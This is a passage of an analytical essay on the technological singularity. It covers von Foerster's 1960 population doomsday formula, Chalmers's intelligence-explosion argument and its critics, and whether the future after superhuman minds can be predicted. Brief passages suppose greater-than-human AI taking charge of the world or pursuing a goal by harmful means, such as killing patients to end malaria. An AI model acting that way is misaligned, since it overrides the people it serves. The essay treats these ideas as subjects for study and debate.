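The infinity also depends on thinking being the only step that takes time. If each generation of machines must also wait three months for a factory to make its chips, the intervals never fall below three months and speed never becomes infinite. Speed would still eventually grow about sixteenfold a year.

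Yudkowsky later marked the article "obsolete" and stopped endorsing its estimate, which put the singularity no later than 2021. Chalmers also accepts that physical limits would stop the series. But he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those limits, so the process could go far beyond human ability before it stopped.

### The population doomsday of November 2026

One hyperbolic forecast has already been tested against events. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

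Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that humans are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate against nature more effectively, so its growth rate should rise with its size. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

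where N is the population and t is the date in years. The typical error was about 7%. Since the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles roughly every time the remaining time halves.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 13 November 2025 | 179 | just over 8 |

For about thirty years, the real population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told *Newsweek* that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993 (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). By then people in much of the world were having fewer children, which the formula did not allow for. As of 2019 the United Nations expected the population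 to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The exact date was a joke. Gibbs reports that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. Luis Rocha, a computer scientist who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that later readers have missed its purpose, which was to show how extrapolation fails when a system can regulate itself and to persuade people to limit population growth deliberately. Von Foerster's paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population that would keep families at just above two children.

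Even if families had not become smaller, the formula would have failed before its final date, because it requires the population to double between November 2025 and May 2026, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. Its good fit to two thousand years of data was therefore no reason to trust it near that date, when it required growth that had never happened before and could not happen.

The fit to the distant past may also have been worse than it looked. Yakovenko, a physicist who repeated the fit with data up to 2023, finds that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, and links the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Extrapolating the hyperbolic growth gives an infinity in 2030.

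A feedback loop of this kind may still be possible. One plausible explanation of the old trend is that more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which this loop makes population grow at a rate proportional to its square, as in the table of worked examples above. The loop broke because richer people stopped having more children, so extra output no longer produced extra thinkers. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could repair it by turning money into researchers directly. A company can copy a program as soon as it has a computer to run it on, so family size would no longer limit the number of researchers, though something else might still stop the loop.

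### Four kinds of break

Sandberg mentions a view of infinities in equations that fits this case well: they do not occur in reality, but they "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". World population did go through such a change, but towards slower growth. "Break" can therefore mean several different things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another:

- **An infinite quantity.** History has no known example. Sandberg lists infinite progress among nine meanings of "singularity" and says that few people, if any, consider it plausible.
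- **A jump in the growth rate.** Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress became many times faster around 1990. Nothing became infinite, and people remained in charge.
- **A new kind of agent in charge.** Vinge's precedent is the rise of humans among the other animals, which took a very long time by the calendar.
- **The end of a way of life.** The Spanish conquest ended the Inca state within a few decades, with no new kind of mind and no general acceleration of technology.

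None of the four definitions requires an infinite quantity. The one in Ulam's sentence requires only the end of a way of life. Kurzweil's also requires very fast change, but not a jump in the growth rate, since he expects the existing trend to continue smoothly. Vinge's and Anissimov's require a new kind of agent, or at least a mind that could take charge if people let it. Vinge also expected a jump in the growth rate, but he would still count a "soft takeoff" lasting a century as a singularity.

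A new kind of agent could arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model, based on a suggestion of Yudkowsky's, in which machine intelligence improves by the same amount every year. Suppose that nearly all people score between 95 and 105 on some scale, and that machines start at zero and gain one point a year. The machines would look stupid for most of a century and then pass through the human range in ten years. People would experience this steady improvement as a sudden leap.

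### From a smarter machine to an abrupt break

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still. Chalmers turned this into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse:

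1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead.

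For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. For the second, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, since most programs can be improved. Some methods may not extend so easily. His example is having babies, the standard way to make a human-level intelligence, because better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

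The argument depends mostly on its third premise. That premise relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 22%.

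Chalmers defends the thesis by arguing that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. He writes that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed "nothing of importance". He doubts that evolution stopped near the highest possible intelligence, and thinks the process is more likely to stop because people or machines choose to stop it. But when he raised this possibility at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not prevent such research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

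Even if every premise is true, this argument does not establish an abrupt break. Chalmers takes "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, and the first step may take centuries. An abrupt break also requires that the generations of machines follow each other quickly, that skill at designing machines brings other important skills, and that the rest of the world can change as fast as the machines can think. Chalmers discusses the first two assumptions but largely sets aside the effects of physical work and institutions.

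### Whether each improvement gets harder

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proportionality assumption in 1998, in a published debate about Vinge's essay. He imagined an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard and the first improvement takes a year, each later one takes about 1% less time than the one before, and infinitely many fit into 101 years. But if the task becomes 1% harder each time, every improvement takes a full year, and intelligence grows at a steady 1% a year.

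Hanson thought tasks usually get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers learn more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because designing the next chip had become harder. He also argued that smarter workers would produce a one-time jump in economic output, not a permanently higher growth rate.

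This last point is right about a single improvement. But Good's argument concerns improvements that lead to further improvements, and a long enough series of one-time jumps amounts to a higher growth rate. Hanson's examples of growing difficulty are stronger, and Good's defenders need evidence that machine design is different to answer them.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes a related distinction between being good at a task and being good at improving oneself. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved their learning algorithms, which people still had to improve by hand. This was true in 2016, but a speech recogniser could not have rewritten its own software however good it became, so the example is weak evidence about machines that can write programs and run experiments.

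Walsh also points out that some problems get harder much faster than computers improve. If adding one city to a delivery route doubles the time needed to find the best route, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities. He accepts that approximate methods often get around this in practice.

In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. He calls himself a sceptic because he defines the singularity by that growth, but what he predicted would be a singularity under Anissimov's definition.

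The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest recent case against an explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders have not provided the strong evidence it needs. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. For example, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries would be hard for any researcher to make.

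Thorstad has a good answer to Chalmers's example of Turing. The example is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will stay high over many generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not invent the computer.

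He is less convincing when he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, he notes, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, "exponential growth in intelligence" has no fixed meaning, which is a problem for both sides.

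Chalmers recognised how much depended on the proportionality thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, he was disappointed that none had focused on it. He also repeated a parody he heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. A "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anybody expects one, presumably because a 10% better teacher does not produce 10% better teachers and human brains have limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish the conclusion.

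### Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Falling returns do not settle the matter either, because research effort can rise to make up for them. Thorstad reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued because companies spent vastly more on research. He considers such increases unsustainable, and for human researchers they probably are. But if AI systems do the research, every gain in efficiency lets the same computers do more of it. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity.

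Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software also doubles the amount of research that a fixed number of computers can do. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, it takes only three quarters as long, and progress speeds up. If it needs three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. The dividing line is twice as much work, as it was in Yudkowsky's series.

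Sandberg describes an economic model in which the pace of discovery depends on equipment, researchers and existing knowledge, and part of the economy's output pays for more equipment. The model can reach infinity at a finite date even if the number of researchers never grows, provided that equipment and existing knowledge together contribute enough to new discoveries, though neither has to be enough alone.

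An explosion in software alone would have to occur without the extra equipment. AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and a thousand times as many automated researchers sharing the same machines might spend most of their time waiting. Thorstad finds a similar problem in scaling laws, the formulas that relate an AI model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In the leading versions, a shortage of one input can hold back progress even if the others are plentiful.

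Automated researchers might make up for some of the shortage by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Whether software alone could cause an abrupt break depends heavily on how much of the shortage they can make up for.

### How fast the world could respond

Machines might improve very quickly without the rest of the world doing so. The philosopher Max More, another participant in the 1998 debate, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but doubted that it would quickly become far more intelligent, since humans have not found a way to raise their own intelligence. His more important objection was that even a sudden superintelligence would change the world gradually, because it would need money, experiments, equipment and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for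 decades before they reorganised well enough for the computers to raise productivity much.

Thorstad calculates that if nine tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Designing a drug in an afternoon would save years, but patients would still have to take it long enough to show whether it was safe.

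Chalmers writes that even if machines could not become much more intelligent than people, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. But much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and a being that finished the physics in a second would still have had to wait for those plants to be built.

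More allowed that physical work might stop being the slow part if advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence. He also thought that a few superintelligent machines would make little difference to the world economy, but that a large number could speed it up considerably. Copying software costs little compared with training people, so a shortage of superintelligent workers might not last long.

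More's objection is strongest against a transformation within days or weeks and much weaker against one that takes ten or twenty years. A decade or two is long enough to build factories and change laws, though still extraordinarily fast by historical standards. More reserved the word "singularity" for a nearly vertical curve, so he would not have used it for this slower change. Vinge and Anissimov would have used it if the change produced a mind greater than any human's, regardless of how long the factories took to build.

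## Whether the future after a singularity can be predicted

A transition lasting twenty years would give people far more time to adjust than one lasting a week, but they might be no better at foreseeing where it would end. When Vinge called the later world "unknowable", his reason was the kind of mind that would run it, not how quickly that mind would arrive. People who use the word run together at least three claims:

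- Nobody can foresee the details of what will happen.
- Nobody can give better than even odds on any outcome. Asked whether humans will survive, for example, a forecaster can do no better than toss a coin.
- Nobody alive today could understand the outcome even if someone showed it to them.

Any of these can be true without the others. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next July, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Nobody can predict which ticket will win a fair lottery, but everyone understands the result. A dog may know that its owner leaves the house every weekday morning without knowing what a job is. People might likewise predict parts of a world they could not understand.

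The claim about odds is hard to state consistently because the odds depend on how the possible futures are divided. If the possibilities are "humans survive" and "humans die out", and each is equally likely, survival has one chance in two. If they are "humans survive and stay in charge", "humans survive under other minds" and "humans die out", again equally likely, survival has two chances in three. Anyone who thinks one of these lists is right already claims to know something about the future.

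Ulam's sentence makes none of the three claims. Kurzweil uses the limits of human understanding to justify the name "singularity", but does not include them in his definition. Anissimov's definition does not mention prediction, and neither does the title of a Singularity Institute page, "The Singularity Is the Technological Creation of Smarter-than-Human Intelligence" (cited in Sandberg's 2013 *Models of Technological Singularity*). Some later writers do include unpredictability. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes inherent unpredictability part of its definition, and argues that people can expect profound changes without being able to say what they will be.

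Vinge at times makes the strongest of the three claims. His comparison with a flatworm, which could not appreciate an opera even from the front row, is about understanding as well as foresight. But he is not consistent. In a short essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, he writes that the world after the singularity is "beyond human knowing", and then describes it. In his description, billions of linked minds merge to work on hard problems and then separate. They compete somewhat like bacteria that swap genes, so the losers' knowledge survives. When he attached the essay to his replies in a 1998 debate, he called it one "possible flavor of unknowability" and added a smiley.

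### The argument from greater minds

Vinge did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to something like this:

1. After a singularity, the state of the world depends on the choices of greater-than-human minds.
2. To predict a mind's choices, one must be at least as intelligent as that mind.
3. Therefore, people today cannot predict the state of the world after a singularity.

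In the 1998 debate, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, questioned the first premise, arguing that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything. He pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Dominance also depends on what one counts, so humans and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth. If superhuman machines mostly wanted things that people do not use, much of human life could go on and would be about as predictable as it is now. Vinge thought this plausible and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, although "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck on Earth.

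Nielsen's scenario weakens the premise but doesn't remove it. If human life continued only because greater minds had no interest in disturbing it, its future would still depend on their choices. Predicting that future would require predicting that those minds would stay uninterested.

The argument depends more on the second premise. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents a version of it as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

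At most, the proof shows that a less intelligent predictor cannot predict every decision a superintelligence makes. Some decisions may still be predictable. For example, when a chess player has only one legal move, a child who knows the rules can predict it. The proof also assumes that the predictor must work out each decision unaided, but someone who ran a copy of the program on a second computer could read off its decisions in advance without being clever. Yampolskiy claims only that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they know its goals, and allows that they may do better than random guessing. Even if the proof succeeds, then, it supports only the claim about details.

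### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

People can sometimes predict a system's goal without being able to predict its actions. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make. If they could have worked out its moves themselves, they could have played as well as it did. But as Yampolskiy notes, they could predict that it would try to win.

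In chess, the winner becomes easier to predict as the gap in skill between the players widens. A spectator can be 91% sure that a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent will win, and 99% sure if the gap is 800 points. The stronger player's moves are much harder to predict. Even if the spectator could guess each one half the time, which is generous, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in a trillion. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the mind being predicted. In chess this is roughly right about moves but wrong about results.

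Yudkowsky calls this state of mind, in which people become less sure of a system's actions and more sure of the outcome, "Vingean uncertainty". Despite the name, the account of it that Yampolskiy quotes explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds greater than their own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the idea of Vingean uncertainty to existing AI systems, whose actions become harder to predict in any field where they overtake people. It adds that this makes it hard to write concrete stories about how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Such stories need specific actions, which people cannot foresee.

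The comparison with chess has limits. The rules of chess define winning, but Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people may know a system's goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better". Chess spectators can also ignore how the winner won. If a superhuman machine set out to eliminate malaria, people might be confident that it would succeed and still worry about its method, since it could kill either the mosquitoes or the patients. Spectators can also confidently predict that a machine will beat a person, but not who will win a game between two equally strong machines. A world with several rival superhuman minds might be more like that game.

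Watching a system for a long time does not fully solve the problem of unknown goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who sees how an AI system behaves in one environment but cannot see its internal model of the world. Two systems with different internal models can act alike in that environment and differently in a new one, so the observer may not be able to predict a system's next decisions from its past behaviour. The paper distinguishes weak predictability, where the observer can rule out at least one decision, from strong predictability, where the observer can rule out all but one.

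This is a further problem for the second premise, because superior intelligence may make a mind hard to predict, but other things can too. An observer much cleverer than the system could still lack the information needed to tell which internal model it has. Yampolskiy also quotes the suggestion that an AI system less competent than people overall could surprise them by searching among options that humans find difficult to explore.

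Chess is also a poor illustration of the claim that people could not understand the outcome, since everyone understands checkmate. For that claim, Yampolskiy cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Its researchers use the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that can win with strategies people could not invent and would not recognise as successful in advance. In the most extreme case, people would not understand the strategies even after glimpsing them. One argument for the possibility of such agents is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated all the methods of the twentieth, although people in both centuries had the same kind of brain.

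The example is a good warning against overconfidence, but it shows the effects of missing knowledge rather than limited intelligence. A tenth-century general who saw a radio would not have known how it could win a battle, but somebody could have explained it to him in an afternoon, whereas nobody can explain opera to a flatworm. Partial understanding is also possible. In another example Yampolskiy quotes, people find a giant alien machine and do not know what it is for, but they could still guess that its metal pipes are made to hold their shape and that its superconducting cables carry power.

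### The debate of 1998

The 1998 debate in which Hanson and More questioned the speed of the transition was also about prediction. Hanson, the organiser, said in a message titled *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998) that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did so. I. J. Good and Gunther Stent were invited but did not contribute, according to the invitation list in Hanson's introduction, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge answered all thirteen, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. Hanson opened that discussion with *Singularity discussion has begun* (1998), in which he asked everyone to make clear early on which claims they were debating.

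The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already tried to do this in a 1997 message to the list. He proposed keeping "singularity" for the event itself, whether or not people could predict its results, and calling the limit to foresight "the horizon". In 1998 he again separated unpredictability from superintelligence and from very fast progress, and argued that unpredictability was a much stronger claim than it sounded. It means that people cannot find out what the later world will be like, not just that they know little about it. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell what effect any present action would have. This unwelcome consequence does not make the claim false, but Vinge evidently did not fully accept the claim, since he had recommended some routes to the singularity as safer than others.

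Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he thought some of their behaviour should be predictable from economics. His most ambitious idea was to predict the world from the goals of whoever ran it. The people who built the first superintelligence could choose its values, and it would then have the power to make the world fit those values. Influential people might be likely to choose from only a few values, so the future might have only a few "tracks", each leading to a world that contained as much as possible of one chosen value.

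This prediction works like the one about chess, with values in place of the rules that define winning. It depends on the builders getting the values right. Bostrom thought they would unless they made a serious mistake. He considered a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches perfectly possible, but could not see why anyone would build one. If builders can easily produce values they did not intend, there are many more tracks, because the possibilities are no longer limited to what somebody wants.

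The prediction of a colonisation wave is less sensitive to mistakes about a mind's goals, since a mind that wanted benches and one that wanted happiness would both need matter and energy. But the prediction assumes a mind that always wants more of something, and a machine built to run one city's trains well might never leave the city.

Bostrom conceded that even if people knew which value had won, they might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would best serve it, or to imagine what it would be like to live in the resulting world. He wrote that later minds could in that sense be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but that this did not rule out useful predictions about how those minds would behave.

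Nielsen answered the claim about odds by arguing that an event is predictable to some extent whenever there are grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American election, for example, the evidence justified a very high probability, though not certainty, that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. Nielsen proposed to start predicting the world after a singularity by ruling out possibilities, which is enough for weak predictability. Even a superhuman mind probably cannot send signals faster than light, because special relativity implies that anyone who could do so could also send them into the past. In 1982 two groups of physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts known since the 1920s, so people may be able to discover further limits without new physics.

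Some limits come from mathematics. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that neither an ordinary computer nor a quantum one can solve it efficiently. A greater mind could solve small cases, but even moderately large ones would need more time and space than it could ever have.

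These limits are solid, but people who ask what the world will be like after a singularity are seldom asking about quantum copying. Nielsen admitted this, and was not sure that anyone could say much about political and economic institutions after one, since forecasts about present institutions are already poor.

Hanson concentrated on understanding, and objected to ranking minds on a single scale on which each cannot understand those well above it. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot handle abstract ideas at all. Humans gained that ability when they acquired language, and their theories of language, logic and computation already cover many kinds of possible minds. A group can also understand things that none of its members does. Hanson saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead, which new kinds of mind might thicken somewhat, but "no sharp horizon".

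Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made a similar point by comparing minds to computers. In his view, a greater mind would differ from a human one as a new computer differs from an old one with less memory and a slower processor, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He thought people could follow any thought it had, given enough time.

Hanson and Sullivan have good reasons to doubt that greater minds would be incomprehensible in principle to humans given enough time. In practice, though, a human who understood events decades late would be little better off than one who never understood them. Chess computers, for example, examine billions of positions. A person who checked one position a second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to check a billion. The person could understand every step, but would learn why the computer had made its move only long after the game had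 finished.

Some useful predictions may not require understanding. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the open discussion, asked how well insects predict people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sensible because people sometimes catch them, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. None of these insects knows what people are thinking. Finney concluded that humans might be able to predict later minds in a similar way, drawing simple conclusions about what to avoid. This may offer only limited protection, since instinct did little to help the species that people have wiped out.

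Several participants worried more about the effect of Vinge's wording than about whether he was right. The Australian writer Damien Broderick quoted Anders Sandberg's complaint that many discussions stop when someone announces that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, much as believers may end an argument by appealing to God's will. Sandberg was objecting to the idea of the singularity as a "Transcension", in which people become something completely different and unknowable. He treated a horizon beyond which prediction fails as a separate idea. Hanson repeated the complaint and applied it to Vinge's word "unknowable". He added that some of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked people for attempting any analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

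Hanson had been having this argument on the mailing list since July. When challenged to derive a prediction from first principles, he offered his own mathematical paper about behaviour after a singularity. He also objected that only a tiny part of what people know takes the form of equations, and that not knowing something today does not mean nobody can learn it.

### Vinge's reply

Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. In his replies, he remarked that these critics instead doubted his claim that the future after a singularity is unknowable, and he gave up much of that claim. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

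This is milder than any of the three claims. It compares one period with another and sets no absolute limit, so it could hold even if people can foresee a fair amount. Vinge still felt drawn to the strong version, but he admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found it increasingly plausible that a superhuman mind could be familiar enough for people to imagine fairly well. Most human thinking is unconscious, and a greater mind might work in much the same way, with conscious thought no deeper than a person's but extraordinarily good intuitions from its unconscious part.

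He enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds and thought that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about odds, because speculation can save lives only if it is more accurate than chance.

However, Vinge did not adopt Bostrom's word "horizon". Later in the discussion, he agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience the change as a horizon that kept moving. But the word suggested to him that the same person would still be there at the end, adapting as people have adapted to earlier technology, and he expected the change to be too large for that. He wrote that a child in some sense includes the embryo it grew from, but that it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that had passed its horizon.

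In his first response, on 7 September, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought most people would agree that their descendants could become very hard to imagine over a billion years. He found Vinge's view radical only because Vinge expected this change within a few years, so he asked for an argument about timing. Nine days later, after Vinge had restated his two points and listed several conflicting scenarios, Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could see, Vinge's concept amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans", with nothing specific enough to sustain a debate.

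Hanson's criticism is a little unfair, because Vinge's concept specifies a cause, unlike Ulam's sentence. But Hanson was right about prediction. To claim that later progress will be less understandable than past progress, Vinge needed to explain how well people understood past progress before it happened, and he didn't.

### Markets, weather and earlier centuries

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, did not comment when Hanson invited him to, but he raised this problem years later in a blog post. If a singularity is a point past which people cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. He asked what was new about an unpredictable future, given futurists' bad record. He added that few people in the 1440s, when Gutenberg was developing the printing press, could have pictured a society in which most people read. Such changes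 surprised people, but they happened over time, and he saw no reason to call them singularities.

Szabo's objection is very effective against the claim about details. Nobody can foresee next year's share prices, although no superhuman minds are involved. If many traders could see that a price would rise tomorrow, they would buy today and it would rise at once. The weather a year ahead cannot be foreseen in detail either, and it does not involve minds. The inability to foresee details therefore cannot distinguish a singularity from ordinary times.

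The objection is weaker against the claim about odds. One reader answered Szabo that people know a good deal about both of his examples. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, with occasional violent swings, and people who argue about global warming disagree by only a few degrees. The reader took Vinge to mean that people would not have even this kind of knowledge about the future after a singularity. They could not say whether the economy would grow much faster, or whether there would be any humans in it.

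Perhaps our ability to predict the future after a singularity should be compared with how well people once imagined the present. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 message to the Extropians list, observes that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. But Benjamin Franklin had already thought of something like cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Vinge's comparison with the past is clearer if his worry is that people will be unable to imagine the possibilities at all, which is worse than being wrong about which one will happen. Nobody can check beforehand whether the real outcome is among those people have imagined. A careful forecaster can only set aside some probability for outcomes nobody has thought of, and that share should probably be large for a world run by greater minds.

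Sandberg's survey of singularity models found few that dealt with predictability. He was not surprised, since experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. Forecasters do better with regularities such as the long-run rise in share prices, but those arose in a world where people own the companies and do much of the trading. Whether similar regularities would survive if greater minds took over is a narrower question than whether the future can be known. Bostrom, who appeals to economic rationality, guesses that some would.

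## How the four definitions overlap and conflict

Vinge and Kurzweil both use unpredictability to justify the name "singularity", but none of the four definitions requires it. The table shows what each definition does require and the causes, effects and dates its author gave.

| | Von Neumann (as Ulam reports) | Vinge | Kurzweil (2005) | Anissimov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining condition | Human affairs as we know them cannot continue | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | Technology changes so fast and deeply that human life changes irreversibly | A greater-than-human intelligence exists |
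| Cause | Technology and changing ways of life | Better hardware, through AI, networks, brain–computer links or biology | The law of accelerating returns | Whatever technology produces such a mind |
| Point or period | A point, at least in appearance | An event that might take hours or more than a century | A period | A "discrete" milestone |
| Role of acceleration | Comes before | Comes before in hardware, and afterwards in everything | Part of the definition | Comes afterwards, and may be part of the definition |
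| Kind of break | End of a way of life | New kind of agent | End of a way of life, on an unbroken trend | New kind of agent |
| Unpredictability claim | None | Sometimes very strong, milder in 1998 | Limited, and used to explain the name | None |
| Date | None | 2005 to 2030 | 2045 | None |

Only the first row defines what counts as a singularity. The other rows mostly record what each writer believed, and those beliefs could be false without changing what the word means. Much of the confusion comes from people treating an entry in a lower row as the definition, for example by defining Vinge's singularity as the point where prediction fails.

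### Which definitions imply which

Vinge and Anissimov describe nearly the same event. Any singularity in Anissimov's sense is also one in Vinge's. The reverse is also true, unless Anissimov meant to exclude enhanced humans or to require faster progress.

Kurzweil's 2005 definition nearly implies the one in Ulam's sentence, because if technology has irreversibly changed everything from business to death, human affairs as we know them have not continued. But Ulam's sentence does not imply Kurzweil's definition, because it sets no minimum speed for the final change. If accelerating technology slowly ended paid work and nation states over three centuries, Ulam's sentence could still apply, though few people would call the change very rapid.

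Vinge and Anissimov define the singularity as the creation of a greater-than-human mind, while Ulam and Kurzweil describe a transformation of human life. Neither event implies the other without further assumptions about the world. Human researchers could in principle transform life without creating a greater mind, and a greater mind could exist while human life went on much as before. If greater minds take over research and others adopt their discoveries, Vinge's event will probably bring about Kurzweil's. Inferring Vinge's event from Kurzweil's requires an assumption like Vinge's belief that unaided humans cannot absorb ever faster progress. If he was right, Vinge's singularity must come first, and the choice of definition will affect the date more than the outcome.

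Kurzweil's forecasts show how far apart the dates can be. If the machine he expects by 2029 is far better than people in most fields, a singularity in Vinge's sense happens then or soon afterwards, while Kurzweil's comes in 2045. Someone using Vinge's definition could accept all of Kurzweil's predictions and still say that he put the singularity about sixteen years too late.

In Kurzweil's newer definition, from 2024, people connect their brains to computers and greatly expand their intelligence. They would then have greater-than-human minds, so a singularity in this sense is also one in Vinge's. A superhuman machine that stayed separate from people would satisfy Vinge's and Anissimov's definitions, but it would not be the merger that Kurzweil now describes.

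### Bostrom's three claims

In the 1998 debate, Bostrom distinguished three claims about the singularity, concerning superintelligence, very fast progress (which he called "Verticality") and unpredictability. He thought Vinge believed all three but had not made clear whether all of them were part of the definition. Bostrom asked what people should say if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but the results turned out to have been predicted quite well. They could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge had been mistaken about its nature. He considered this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

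By Vinge's definition, there was a singularity, but he was wrong about what it would be like. Anissimov would have to say the same. By Kurzweil's 2005 definition, there could be a singularity even if the claims in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned out to be wrong, provided that technology changed quickly and deeply enough. None of Bostrom's three claims matches the condition in Ulam's sentence, which is the end of a way of life.

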